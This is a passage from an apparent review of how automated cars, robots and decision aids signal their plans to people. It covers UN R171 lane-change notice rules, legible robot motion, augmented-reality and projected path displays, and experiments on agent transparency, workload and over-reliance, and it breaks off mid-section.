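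However, the drafters left the detailed requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. A set of amendments called the 01 series filled them in, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), and became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs also describes a supplement that removes references to such manoeuvres, apparently from the original version, so that nobody reads that version as permitting them.

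Under the amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), a system may start a manoeuvre by itself only on a motorway and for a good reason, such as following the route. Several other conditions concern the driver's chance to anticipate and stop it:

- The driver must have enough time to reject the announced manoeuvre easily, or to take back control.
- After a rejection, the system may not start the same manoeuvre unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.
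- The system may not start a manoeuvre within seven seconds of asking the driver to look at the road.
- The system must have detected that the driver looked where the manoeuvre requires, within a suitable period beforehand.

According to *Who Is in Control?*, an unofficial post on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, the amended rules require at least three seconds' notice before a lane change, with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration.

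Whether three seconds is enough depends on what the driver is doing. Suppose a driver takes one second to notice the signal, one to understand it, two to check the mirror and decide, and one to respond. That is five seconds, two more than the minimum. But a lane change isn't dangerous the moment it begins. If the car takes another two seconds to reach the lane marking, the driver has just enough time, since turning the wheel against the manoeuvre ends it. A driver who is slower or hesitates would not have enough time.

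The condition about where the driver has looked may matter more than the length of the notice. The original version allows drivers to look away for up to five seconds before the system must prompt them to pay attention, so they could miss a three-second visual signal entirely. A driver who has just checked the mirror has already done part of what the notice period is meant to give them time to do.

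None of the experiments on cars compared different amounts of advance notice, so they don't establish that three seconds is the right minimum. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when a UN working party reviewed a second series of amendments in 2026, delegates asked about the safety evidence behind the earlier changes. The chair replied that the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations.

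## Showing intentions through movement and graphics

A spoken or written notice helps only someone who hears or reads it and works out what it refers to. A machine can sometimes show its next action through the way it moves, or through a picture of its path displayed where it will travel, but only to someone who is looking.

### Predictable and legible movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that making a robot's goal clear can conflict with moving it as people expect. Legible movement lets an observer infer the goal early, whereas predictable movement matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compared predictable movement to the usual scrawl your friends would expect in your diary, and legible movement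 to the clearer handwriting you make an effort to use when somebody else has to read it.

The conflict appears when two possible goals are close together. If a robot reaches straight for the right-hand cup of a pair, the movement at first looks much like a reach for the left-hand cup. A path that swings out to the right makes the goal clear sooner, but people wouldn't expect it.

To plan legible movement, the robot's software needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect robots to be efficient, so an observer judges each possible goal by how costly the movement would be if that were the goal. The cost could simply be the length of the path. When the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability that the observer gives to goal G is proportional to:

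P(G) × exp(−cost of the path from S to Q − lowest cost from Q to G) ÷ exp(−lowest cost from S to G)

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the hand moved. The rest of the formula compares the best path to G that includes the movement so far with the best path to G overall. The further the hand has strayed from an efficient path to G, the less likely the observer thinks G is.

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal. Early moments count more, for instance with a weight of T − t at time t in a movement that lasts T seconds:

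legibility = sum of [P(true goal at time t) × (T − t)] ÷ sum of (T − t)

### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, and a robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of the point midway between them. Its goal is the right-hand cup. One path goes straight there. The other first heads for a point 20 cm forward and 15 cm to the right of the start, then turns in towards the cup. The hand moves forward 10 cm every second on both paths, so both take four seconds. Each 5 cm of path costs one unit, and the observer at first thinks each cup is equally likely to be the goal.

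The formula becomes simple here. The distance already covered costs the same whichever cup is the goal, and the cups start equally far away, so only the remaining distances matter. After one second on the direct path, the hand is 30.9 cm from the right-hand cup and 32.5 cm from the left-hand one. The difference is 1.6 cm, or 0.32 units, and the probability of the right-hand cup is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.32) ≈ 58 percent

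On the bent path the two distances are 30.1 and 34.7 cm, which gives 72 percent. The same calculation for each second gives:

| Seconds | Probability of the right-hand cup, direct path | Probability of the right-hand cup, bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 72% |
| 2 | 71% | 91% |
| 3 | 88% | 95% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% |

With weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the direct path scores 0.60 and the bent path 0.69.

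The bent path is 45.6 cm long, 11 percent longer than the direct path of 41.2 cm. If the hand moved at the same speed on both, the bent path would take 4.4 seconds, less than half a second longer than the direct one, and the observer would be 90 percent sure of the goal after 2.4 seconds instead of 3.1. The delay is worthwhile if the observer is waiting to find out which cup to leave alone, but not if they are busy with something else.

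A larger bend soon becomes absurd. If the hand turns in from a point 40 cm to the right, the observer in the model is 97 percent sure of the target halfway through. But by then the hand is 30 cm to the right of the cup, and the full path is almost twice as long as the direct one. A real observer might well conclude that the robot was reaching for something else or had broken down. The model leaves out those possibilities because it divides all the probability between the two cups. Neither cup explains the movement well, but the right-hand cup gets most of the probability because the left-hand one explains it even less well.

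Dragan and Srinivasa found in *Generating Legible Motion* that their software could keep raising a path's legibility score indefinitely by making the path stranger. They therefore capped the path's total cost. The formula doesn't determine the right cap, so they looked for it by testing paths on people.

### Do people infer the goal sooner?

Dragan and Srinivasa first report an online experiment with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The legible paths scored 6.75 on a scale that combined speed and correctness, the predictable ones scored 5.73, and random guesses would have averaged about 2.5. The difference between the two types of path was statistically significant, but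 the type of path explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

The predictable paths matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, they got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. This disagreement is a problem for the whole method, which relies on knowing what observers consider efficient. People may agree less about an unfamiliar arm with seven joints than about a dot on a screen.

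To find the best cap on exaggeration, the researchers made seven paths for the dot, from direct to extremely exaggerated, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose up to a moderate amount of exaggeration and then levelled off. The researchers were surprised that it didn't fall significantly, but people who saw the most exaggerated path tended to guess immediately or wait until the end. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. Confidence was highest with moderate exaggeration, and people who saw the most exaggerated path more often believed that the robot was heading for neither goal.

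These participants only watched videos. In 2015 Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders beside a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with legible, predictable and "functional" movement. Functional movement reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist about on the way. The main test was an order where the cups stood close together.

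The researchers measured coordination time, from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for its ingredients. Coordination time was 33 percent shorter with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible movement. Coordination took by far the longest with functional movement, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths. When the cups were far apart, legible movement had no advantage over predictable movement.

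However, the whole order did not take significantly less time with legible movement than with predictable movement. Some participants identified the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. They might stop checking after a week with the same robot, but the experiment was too short to find out. Every movement in the experiment also lasted equally long, so the results don't include the extra time that a longer path would take at the same speed.

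Participants rated the legible movement at least as predictable as the predictable one, and some called it "direct" or "efficient". In an online follow-up, 16 people who didn't need to infer the goal chose the predictable movement as closer to their expectations about 70 percent of the time. When a movement helps people, they apparently decide afterwards that they had expected it. A designer who asks users whether a robot moves predictably may therefore learn how easy the robot was to work with, but little about whether they could have predicted its path.

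Researchers have since applied legibility to robots that learn how to move. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier method for ignoring the scene's ambiguity and needing someone to tune the exaggeration by hand. The tea experiment supports this criticism, since exaggeration helped only when the cups were close together. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) adds that a robot with a legible goal can still violate expectations if it jitters or abruptly replans. It recommends that robots move more predictably as uncertainty grows and give extra cues to clarify their next action.

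### Drawing the path in augmented reality

Movement can reveal intentions only once it starts, and then it mainly reveals the goal. Someone who wants to know whether a robot's elbow will hit a shelf needs to see the whole path in advance. Augmented reality can show this path by adding computer graphics to the person's view of the real room.

Szafir (2019), in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*, describes an experiment, published by Walker and colleagues the year before, in which 60 people shared a room with a drone. They moved between workstations to collect materials, but had to give way whenever the drone needed the same station. All of them wore a headset. One group saw no graphics and could judge only from the direction the drone was facing. Each of the others had one design:

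- **Waypoints** marked the planned path in the air, with timers for when the drone would arrive at each point and leave it.
- **An arrow** showed the drone's immediate future movement.
- **A virtual eye** gave the drone a gaze, which it turned towards where it would fly.
- **A small map** showed where the drone was in relation to the person, with an indicator for when it was out of view.

The first three designs significantly reduced the time people lost to interruptions, but the map did not. The map was the only design that didn't show where the drone would go, so this result is consistent with the idea that showing where the drone will go matters more than showing where it is. The waypoints were the only design that people rated as significantly clearer than having no graphics.

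The location of the picture matters as well as its content. In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. The participants used a headset that drew the planned movement over the real table, and a monitor that showed the same plan in a virtual scene. In a third condition, they saw no plan and watched the arm move while holding a stop button. Half of the 14 movements would hit a block, so guessing would be right half the time.

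| | Headset | Monitor | Stop button only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Average time to decide | 12.0 seconds | 19.4 seconds | Not comparable, because the arm was moving |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 35 | 42 | 37 |

The headset did significantly better than the monitor on all three measures. The monitor was not significantly better than the stop button, even though it showed the entire plan in advance. Participants complained that moving the viewpoint with a mouse was awkward, whereas with the headset they could walk around the table. Practice might explain some of the headset's lead over the stop button, because everyone used the button first and saw the same movements each time. Practice can't easily explain the headset's lead over the monitor, because half the participants used the headset first and half used the monitor first.

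Even with the headset, people misjudged almost one movement in four. Software that has the blocks' positions should therefore check for collisions itself and leave people to judge what it can't, such as whether a colleague is about to reach across the table.

Rosen and colleagues first tried an animation of the planned movement, but users had to watch it several times to inspect all of it. They replaced it with a trail of still arms, shaded from light to dark to show the direction. The full system also supports directability, because the wearer can say "move" to approve a plan or ask for another one, but the experiment didn't test this. Over a long session, the graphics sometimes drifted several centimetres from the real arm, which would make an unsafe narrow gap look safe.

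A headset can also show people a machine that is hidden from view. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) compared showing people a robot behind a wall with showing them both the robot and its intended movement. Adding the intended movement lowered the perceived risk of collision from 2.8 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale. People also tended to rate the task as more efficient, but that difference wasn't significant. The risk ratings measure how safe people felt, and a graphic shown in the wrong place could make them feel just as safe.

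A phone can also display a robot's plans, and it costs less than a headset. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot’s Eyes* describes a 2026 study of an Android app that draws a mobile robot's destination, its route and a safety zone around it. The 58 participants watched scenarios and answered questions about what they saw, what it meant and what would happen next, and averaged 86.5 percent. The university says the app made people significantly better at anticipating the robot, but it describes no comparison group, so readers can't tell how much better people did than they would have by looking at the robot alone.

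### Projecting the path on the floor

A projector can draw a robot's route on the floor, where people can see it without wearing or holding anything. The line lies on the floor itself, so it looks right from every side. An image of a three-dimensional arm projected onto a table would look wrong from some sides, because its apparent shape depends on where the viewer stands.

Rosen and colleagues write that these projection systems are expensive and slow to build, that they need controlled lighting, and that objects can block the beam. If the hospital cart had a projector, a trolley in its way would block the projected line just when a nurse would most want to know whether the cart will wait or go around.

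### A car's planned path on the windscreen

Passengers in an automated car face the road ahead, so a windscreen display can draw the car's path over it. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (2022), Colley, Rädler and colleagues compared displays of what the car has detected, what it predicts other road users will do, and what it plans to do. They measured trust, situation awareness and mental load.

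*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that showing the car's own planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. One likely reason is that the car has only one planned path, but on a busy street it may have to predict ten others, any of which could be wrong. Pilots had a similar complaint about traffic displays that showed the entire stored routes of other aircraft.

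However, some predictions are useful to show. If the car slows because it predicts that a cyclist will pull out, drawing the cyclist's predicted path would explain the braking. A designer could draw another road user's predicted path only when it changes the car's plan. On most streets, that would add one or two lines. But if the car missed the cyclist, it would draw nothing, and the passenger would have no sign that anything was wrong.

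### Which channel suits which job

How legible a movement is depends heavily on where the observer is. In the two-cup example, someone opposite the robot sees the hand swing clearly to one side. For someone at the right-hand end of the table, the cups stand one behind the other and the swing comes towards them. At its widest, the bent path brings the hand only 10 cm closer than the direct path does, so from a metre away the hand looks about a tenth larger, a difference that person would hardly notice.

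When several people sit around the table, the path that is clearest to one may be unclear to another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends the legibility calculation to several observers, both for robots that should reveal their goal and for those that should hide it. The most legible path also depends on the number of goals. If a third cup stands between the other two, the most legible path to it is the direct one, because a bend to either side would suggest that the robot is reaching for the cup on that side.

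Movement can reveal more than the next reach if the robot has a choice of steps. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) discusses how the actions in a plan can communicate its goal. Suppose the hospital cart has two equally short routes to the children's ward, and one of them shares its first corridor with the route to surgery. If the cart takes the other route, staff can tell at the first corner where it is going. They still won't know that it will visit the laundry afterwards, which a route map or a sentence would show far more easily.

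Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* that visual signals are spatially precise but can fail in cluttered places, while sounds get through visual clutter but may be lost in noise. Speech suits abstract plans such as "I will rotate the table", which is easy to say and hard to draw, but nobody could follow a spoken list of the angles of seven joints.

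The visual channels compare roughly as follows:

| Channel | Viewing angle | Who can use it | How much of the plan it can show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible movement | Best when the swing crosses the observer's view | Anyone watching, though not equally well | The current goal, or the next choice of route | Spare room and time |
| Headset graphics | The wearer can walk around the path | One person per headset | The whole path, until it becomes cluttered | A headset and careful alignment |
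| Phone graphics | The camera's view differs from the eye's | One person per phone, with a hand occupied | A whole route | A phone and an app |
| Floor projection | Good from any side, unless something blocks the light | Everyone nearby | As far as the projector reaches | A projector and suitable lighting |
| Windscreen graphics | Good from the seat the designers aligned it for | People in the car | The next manoeuvre or stretch of road | A display aligned with the road |

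How the hospital cart should show its path depends mostly on who needs to know it. Visitors won't have a headset or an app, so the cart should keep to routes and turns that make its direction obvious, and perhaps project the next few metres of its path on the floor. A technician checking why it keeps scraping a doorway needs the exact path and has time to put on a headset. A nurse with both hands in the medicine drawer may not see any of these signals, so the cart's rules have to guarantee that it stays still while the drawer is in use.

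## What the extra information costs in attention and effort

Even a clear, well-placed signal takes time and effort to understand. Suppose one person supervises six uncrewed vehicles, each vehicle posts 20 plan changes an hour, and each change takes six seconds to read. The supervisor then spends 720 seconds an hour, or 20 percent of the time, reading plan changes.

Reading is only one of the costs. The supervisor also has to notice each message, combine it with what the other vehicles are doing, check some of the messages, and find their place again in the work they left. With some rough guesses for these, the total is three times the reading time:

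| Cost | Assumption | Time per hour | Share of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the message | 1 second each | 2 minutes | 3% |
| Reading it | 6 seconds each | 12 minutes | 20% |
| Combining it with other information, such as another vehicle's route | 3 seconds each | 6 minutes | 10% |
| Checking it against the map | 30 seconds for one message in ten | 6 minutes | 10% |
| Finding one's place again in other work | 5 seconds each | 10 minutes | 17% |
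| Total | | 36 minutes | 60% |

Reducing one of these demands can leave the others unchanged or even increase them. Cutting a message from 15 words to 8 saves reading time, but the supervisor still loses their place. If the cut words included the vehicle's destination, the supervisor will also need longer to work out whether it will get in another vehicle's way.

Hourly totals also don't show the worst moments. If a storm makes all six vehicles change their plans at once, the supervisor needs about 13 seconds for each message and doesn't reach the last one for more than a minute.

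But a message can also save work. A supervisor who sees a vehicle turn round for no apparent reason might spend a minute finding out why. By the guesses above, a message explaining the turn would take about 18 seconds of the supervisor's time in all. Experiments measure the net effect of the work a message adds and the work it saves. Time spent looking at a display is a poor guide to that effect, because students defending a simulated ship in a study by Vallières and colleagues did worse with a change list even though they hardly looked at it.

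### Adding plans, reasons and outcomes in steps

Many experiments add information in steps that follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. In this research, an "agent" may carry out actions or only propose them. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, explains the model's three levels, which correspond to the three levels of situation awareness:

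1. **Plans.** The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, such as "Boat 2 will search the harbour."
2. **Reasoning.** The constraints and trade-offs behind the plan, such as "Boat 2 is the closest vehicle with a working camera."
3. **Projected outcomes.** What the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the projection is, such as "Boat 2 should arrive in nine minutes, or twelve if the fog thickens."

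People can use the plan to anticipate the agent's next action and the projected outcome to anticipate its consequences. The agent's reasoning helps them decide whether to believe either one.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three displays for people sending uncrewed vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. Participants completed eight missions with each display, and Plan A was the wrong choice in three of the eight. The simplest display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning, as text and as a wheel with a wedge for each factor, such as speed or coverage. The third also marked uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

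| Display | Correct advice that participants accepted | Faulty advice that participants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

When three in eight recommendations were faulty, participants made the right choice about 68 percent of the time with the simplest display, 80 percent with the next and 86 percent with the fullest. Adding uncertainty information significantly helped them reject faulty advice, but not accept correct advice. Participants seem to have made better decisions without measurably more time or effort, since neither response time nor NASA-TLX workload differed significantly between the displays.

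Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, studied a similar agent that helped participants defend a base. In a preliminary 2016 report, described by Bhaskara, the group compared three displays. The first showed the agent's plans and reasoning, the second added projected outcomes, and the third also added uncertainty. Participants accepted correct advice most often with the third display but rated it the least usable. They rated the second the most usable. The 2016 report gave no significance tests for these differences. According to Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the 2020 study found that people used the agent's advice more accurately when the agent was more transparent, without taking longer or reporting more workload.

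Tatasciore and colleagues ran a larger test of their own. In it, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing each time between two vehicles based on arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. A decision aid recommended one of the two and was right 75 percent of the time. The simpler display showed how much weight the aid gave each factor. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the aid preferred on each factor, with bar charts of how the aid had adjusted the scores for conditions such as rain.

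Students accepted 91 percent of correct advice with the fuller display and 86 percent with the simpler one. With the fuller display, they also reached a correct decision in about 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and rated their workload slightly lower, at 4.2 out of 10 instead of 4.5. All three differences were statistically significant. The bar charts took time to read, but they probably saved the students more time in mental arithmetic.

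### Better awareness, slower comprehension

Ship navigators also gained from a fuller display, but took longer to understand it. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 navigators with a system that automatically steers a ship clear of collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the project observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they needed to know, then developed the displays in workshops with five.

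In the experiment, the navigators interpreted 16 simple and complex traffic situations. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. Fuller displays improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. But when the display included the reasoning, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions.

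Complex traffic lowered the navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension with every display. But the fuller displays maintained the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning even in complex traffic. This result is less impressive because a display that includes the reasoning already contains much of the answer to a question about it. It still shows that the navigators could find and use the information under these conditions.

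The delay matters more when things happen quickly. If the reasoning adds ten seconds, two ships approaching each other at a combined 30 knots get about 150 metres closer, which is little if they are several miles apart. A car on a motorway travels 300 metres in ten seconds, and its driver may have had only three seconds' notice. Van de Merwe and colleagues urge caution about using such displays where time is critical.

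### Army aviators with four tasks at once

The navigators only had to interpret what they saw, but pilots usually have to read a display while doing several other things. A recent US Army study tried to reproduce this. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, the aviators had to put out warning lights, respond to radio calls, hold a drifting circle on a target and balance the fuel in two tanks, all at once.

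Automation could take over any of these tasks. It estimated the aviator's workload from events in the simulation and acted when the estimate rose above one threshold or fell below another. In two of the four ten-minute sessions, an extra panel displayed the estimate and the thresholds. It could show the estimate for the last ten seconds and a projection for the next five, so aviators had a chance to see a change coming. The panel also let them adjust, to some extent, how the automation made its decisions. In the other two sessions, they saw only the switches for each task. The researchers also varied whether the automation acted by itself or suggested a change and let the aviator decide.

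Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend hiding it by default and letting pilots call it up. But the averages they publish don't support most of this:

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload after the session (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload during the session (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
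| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Score for putting out warning lights (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Comprehension questions (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Projection questions (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |

The text describes multitasking, monitoring and projection as worse with the panel, but the averages for all three are better. The main evidence for higher workload is a test that combined ten measures, which can show that two conditions differ without showing which is harder. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that the panel raises or lowers workload.

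The drop in comprehension is the most credible drawback because it appears in both the text and the averages. Most of the drop came from sessions in which the automation switched tasks by itself, where the score fell from 0.70 to 0.57. When the aviators made the decision, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. People reading a panel may miss a change that they didn't have to approve.

The large gain in projection also needs careful interpretation. Vogl and colleagues' example of a projection question is how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which someone could answer correctly without knowing which task the automation would take next.

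### Why the results conflict

Reviews of this research are more encouraging than the Army's conclusions. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and concluded that showing an agent's reasoning tends to improve decisions, but that adding more information does not reliably improve them further. Workload ratings did not change in any of the three studies that collected them. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, about half of them military. It reports a general trend towards better awareness and performance, with no added workload for people who responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. But the results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Sargent and colleagues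 as further evidence that transparency can improve decisions without requiring more time or effort.

These reviews share some of their evidence, so they are not independent. Bhaskara and van de Merwe, for instance, both cover work on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that travels with soldiers. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't prove that the extra information takes no more attention or effort, because a small experiment can easily miss an increase of a few percent.

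Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure effort. Someone who gets more information can slow down, which lengthens response times; try harder, which raises workload ratings; or ignore some of it, which may affect neither. The navigators apparently slowed down, so an experiment that measured only their workload would have found no effect. In a route-planning experiment that Wright and colleagues published in 2015, participants also spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included reasoning.

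Physical measures can pick up effort that people don't report. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir discuss one study that found signs of extra workload in people's pupil size. They also report longer eye fixations with more transparency, and one increase in NASA-TLX scores that the researchers attributed to the amount of reading.

Having less spare time or attention can also shrink the benefits of extra information, but it doesn't always turn them into losses. Tatasciore and colleagues gave students up to 25 seconds for each decision and no other tasks. The students needed about 11 seconds, so a few seconds of extra reading could not make them miss the deadline. In a 2023 experiment by the same group, participants had other tasks as well. More transparency again made their decisions more accurate, but it no longer made them faster or lowered their workload. It didn't slow them down or raise their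 workload either. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, put participants under time pressure and also found that transparency made decisions more accurate without raising workload.

Results can differ even between experiments in the same setting. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. Transparency brought benefits in the first two, but the third had a different result.

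Researchers also use the same label for different things. "High transparency" meant uncertainty in Mercado's experiment and predicted use of resources in the work on the squad robot. In another experiment by Wright and colleagues, on a convoy, it meant the age of the report behind a recommendation. The Army's panel combined history information, a projection, thresholds and some control over the automation. If a panel that combines so many features causes trouble, nobody can tell which one to remove.

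### What projections add by themselves

The best evidence on projections alone comes from experiments that added them as a separate step. In a 2016 study by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara describes, participants followed the squad robot through an obstacle course while watching for targets. One display showed the robot's status and reasoning. The next added an icon for the robot's predicted outcome, with one to three red blocks to show how severely that outcome would use up resources. The researchers periodically paused the simulation to ask participants what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next.

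Adding the predicted outcomes improved participants' answers about the future, which is unsurprising because the display then showed those answers. It also improved their answers about the robot's reasoning, a more informative result because the display already showed that reasoning without the predictions. Knowing what the robot expected may have made its reasons easier to follow. Scores on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that measures perceived workload, did not differ significantly between the displays.

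When Selkowitz and colleagues also showed uncertainty, by making some blocks semi-transparent, participants no longer did significantly better than with the simpler displays. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports that adding uncertainty did not increase people's trust any further. In Mercado's study, by contrast, showing uncertainty helped people reject faulty advice. The participants in the squad-robot study had no advice to reject, so they had more information to read but no way to act on it.

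Projections can also do harm, as in the 2015 route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues. Participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, trying to save fuel and battery power. They used significantly more fuel when the agent showed its reasoning with a bar chart of how each route would affect the mission's total resources than when it showed its reasoning alone. They spent no longer at each checkpoint, so response times alone would not have revealed the problem. Battery use did not differ significantly, and neither did resource use in a simpler version without the robot.

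Pilots in NASA's tests reported no extra workload from a projected flight path. Projections seem to add little effort, but whether they improve decisions depends on what they show and on the task.

The step-by-step experiments added projections only for people who already had the agent's reasoning, so they didn't test the plan and its projected outcome alone. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that these two might be enough when time is short, but Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this. The idea is attractive because the reasoning was the part that slowed the navigators down.

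But leaving out the reasoning to save effort could cause supervisors to miss more mistakes. Mercado's participants rejected 55 percent of faulty plans without the agent's reasoning and 67 percent with it. A supervisor who sees only that a boat will arrive in nine minutes can't tell that the agent has overlooked a sandbank. Leaving out the reasoning therefore makes most sense when the agent is rarely wrong or the supervisor can easily undo its mistakes.

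### Whether fuller displays make people less critical

A detailed explanation can make advice look as if someone has already checked it. People who see a fuller display may therefore check less for themselves and accept more bad advice than they would with a plainer one.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured this checking directly. Participants assigned vehicles to missions using an imperfect decision aid. They could check its advice with a calculator, but lost some money each time they did. With more transparency, participants checked the advice less often. Their decisions were no more accurate and apparently no worse, and their workload did not change. Less checking isn't harmful in itself if the display already shows what participants would have used the calculator to find out. When the stakes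 were higher, participants checked more and rejected more of the faulty advice.

The students in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues used correct advice more often with the fuller display, but got no better at spotting faulty advice. They rejected 73 percent of it, against 72 percent with the simpler display. Tatasciore and colleagues describe the overall change as a stronger bias towards agreeing with the aid. They calculate bias with a standard formula:

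c = −½ × [z(share of correct advice accepted) + z(share of faulty advice accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, and a more negative c means a greater tendency to accept advice. With the simpler display, students accepted 86 percent of correct advice and 28 percent of faulty advice, so c was about −0.25. With the fuller display, they accepted 91 and 27 percent, and c was about −0.36.

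The measured bias therefore grew even though students accepted no more faulty advice than before. In 100 missions with 25 faulty recommendations, they would have followed about seven of the 25 with either display. The fuller display did not make them careless, but disappointingly, it did not help them catch faults.

One likely reason is that the display and the advice came from the same faulty calculation. If the aid missed rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was also missing from the bar chart, and students could catch the mistake only by comparing the chart with the map. In Mercado's experiment, the supporting information was always accurate. The agent's advice was wrong because it didn't account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions, which participants received separately. They could compare the agent's reliable reasoning with this information, and they became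 much better at rejecting faulty advice.

Other experiments provide stronger evidence of harm. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bhaskara and others in which people with a fuller display rejected less of the faulty advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants accepted significantly fewer faulty recommendations when they could see the agent's reasoning, but most of this benefit disappeared when the display also gave the age of the report behind the recommendation. The extra detail seems to have made the situation more ambiguous, and participants may have responded by going along with the agent.

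People's expectations may explain some of these differences. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew in advance how reliable the aid would be. A fuller display helped them reject faulty advice when they expected an unreliable aid, but not when they expected a reliable one. They may have read the details closely only when they expected errors. If so, fuller displays help people least in catching the rare errors of automation that usually works.

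A designer might try to direct people's attention by having the aid show how confident it is. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with about half of their students. The aid displayed either "highly confident", meaning it was right 90 percent of the time, or "somewhat confident", meaning it was right 60 percent of the time. The label made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time or workload, and it did not make the fuller display any more useful.

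The students did pay attention to the aid's stated confidence, however. When the aid was highly confident rather than somewhat confident, they decided about 1.7 seconds faster and accepted more correct advice, but they rejected only 64 percent of faulty advice, down from 74 percent. Missions with correct advice and missions with faulty advice were equally common, so the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out.

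Confidence information had worked better in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid to deal with icing. Pilots who saw how confident the aid was in each case were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so pilots who always did the opposite of that advice would have been right 75 percent of the time. Students who did the same with their aid's "somewhat confident" advice would have been wrong in 60 percent of those missions.

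## Ways to reduce the cost

Designers can try to reduce the work that extra information creates by compressing messages, adjusting the level of detail automatically, letting people adjust it, using senses that are less busy, or moving explanations to a quieter time.

### Compressing the message

The smallest correct interface for the hospital cart merges only states that a nurse never needs to tell apart. If the display is still too demanding, the designer has to merge states whose differences do matter, while losing as little useful information as possible. A technique called the information bottleneck looks for the set of labels that maximises:

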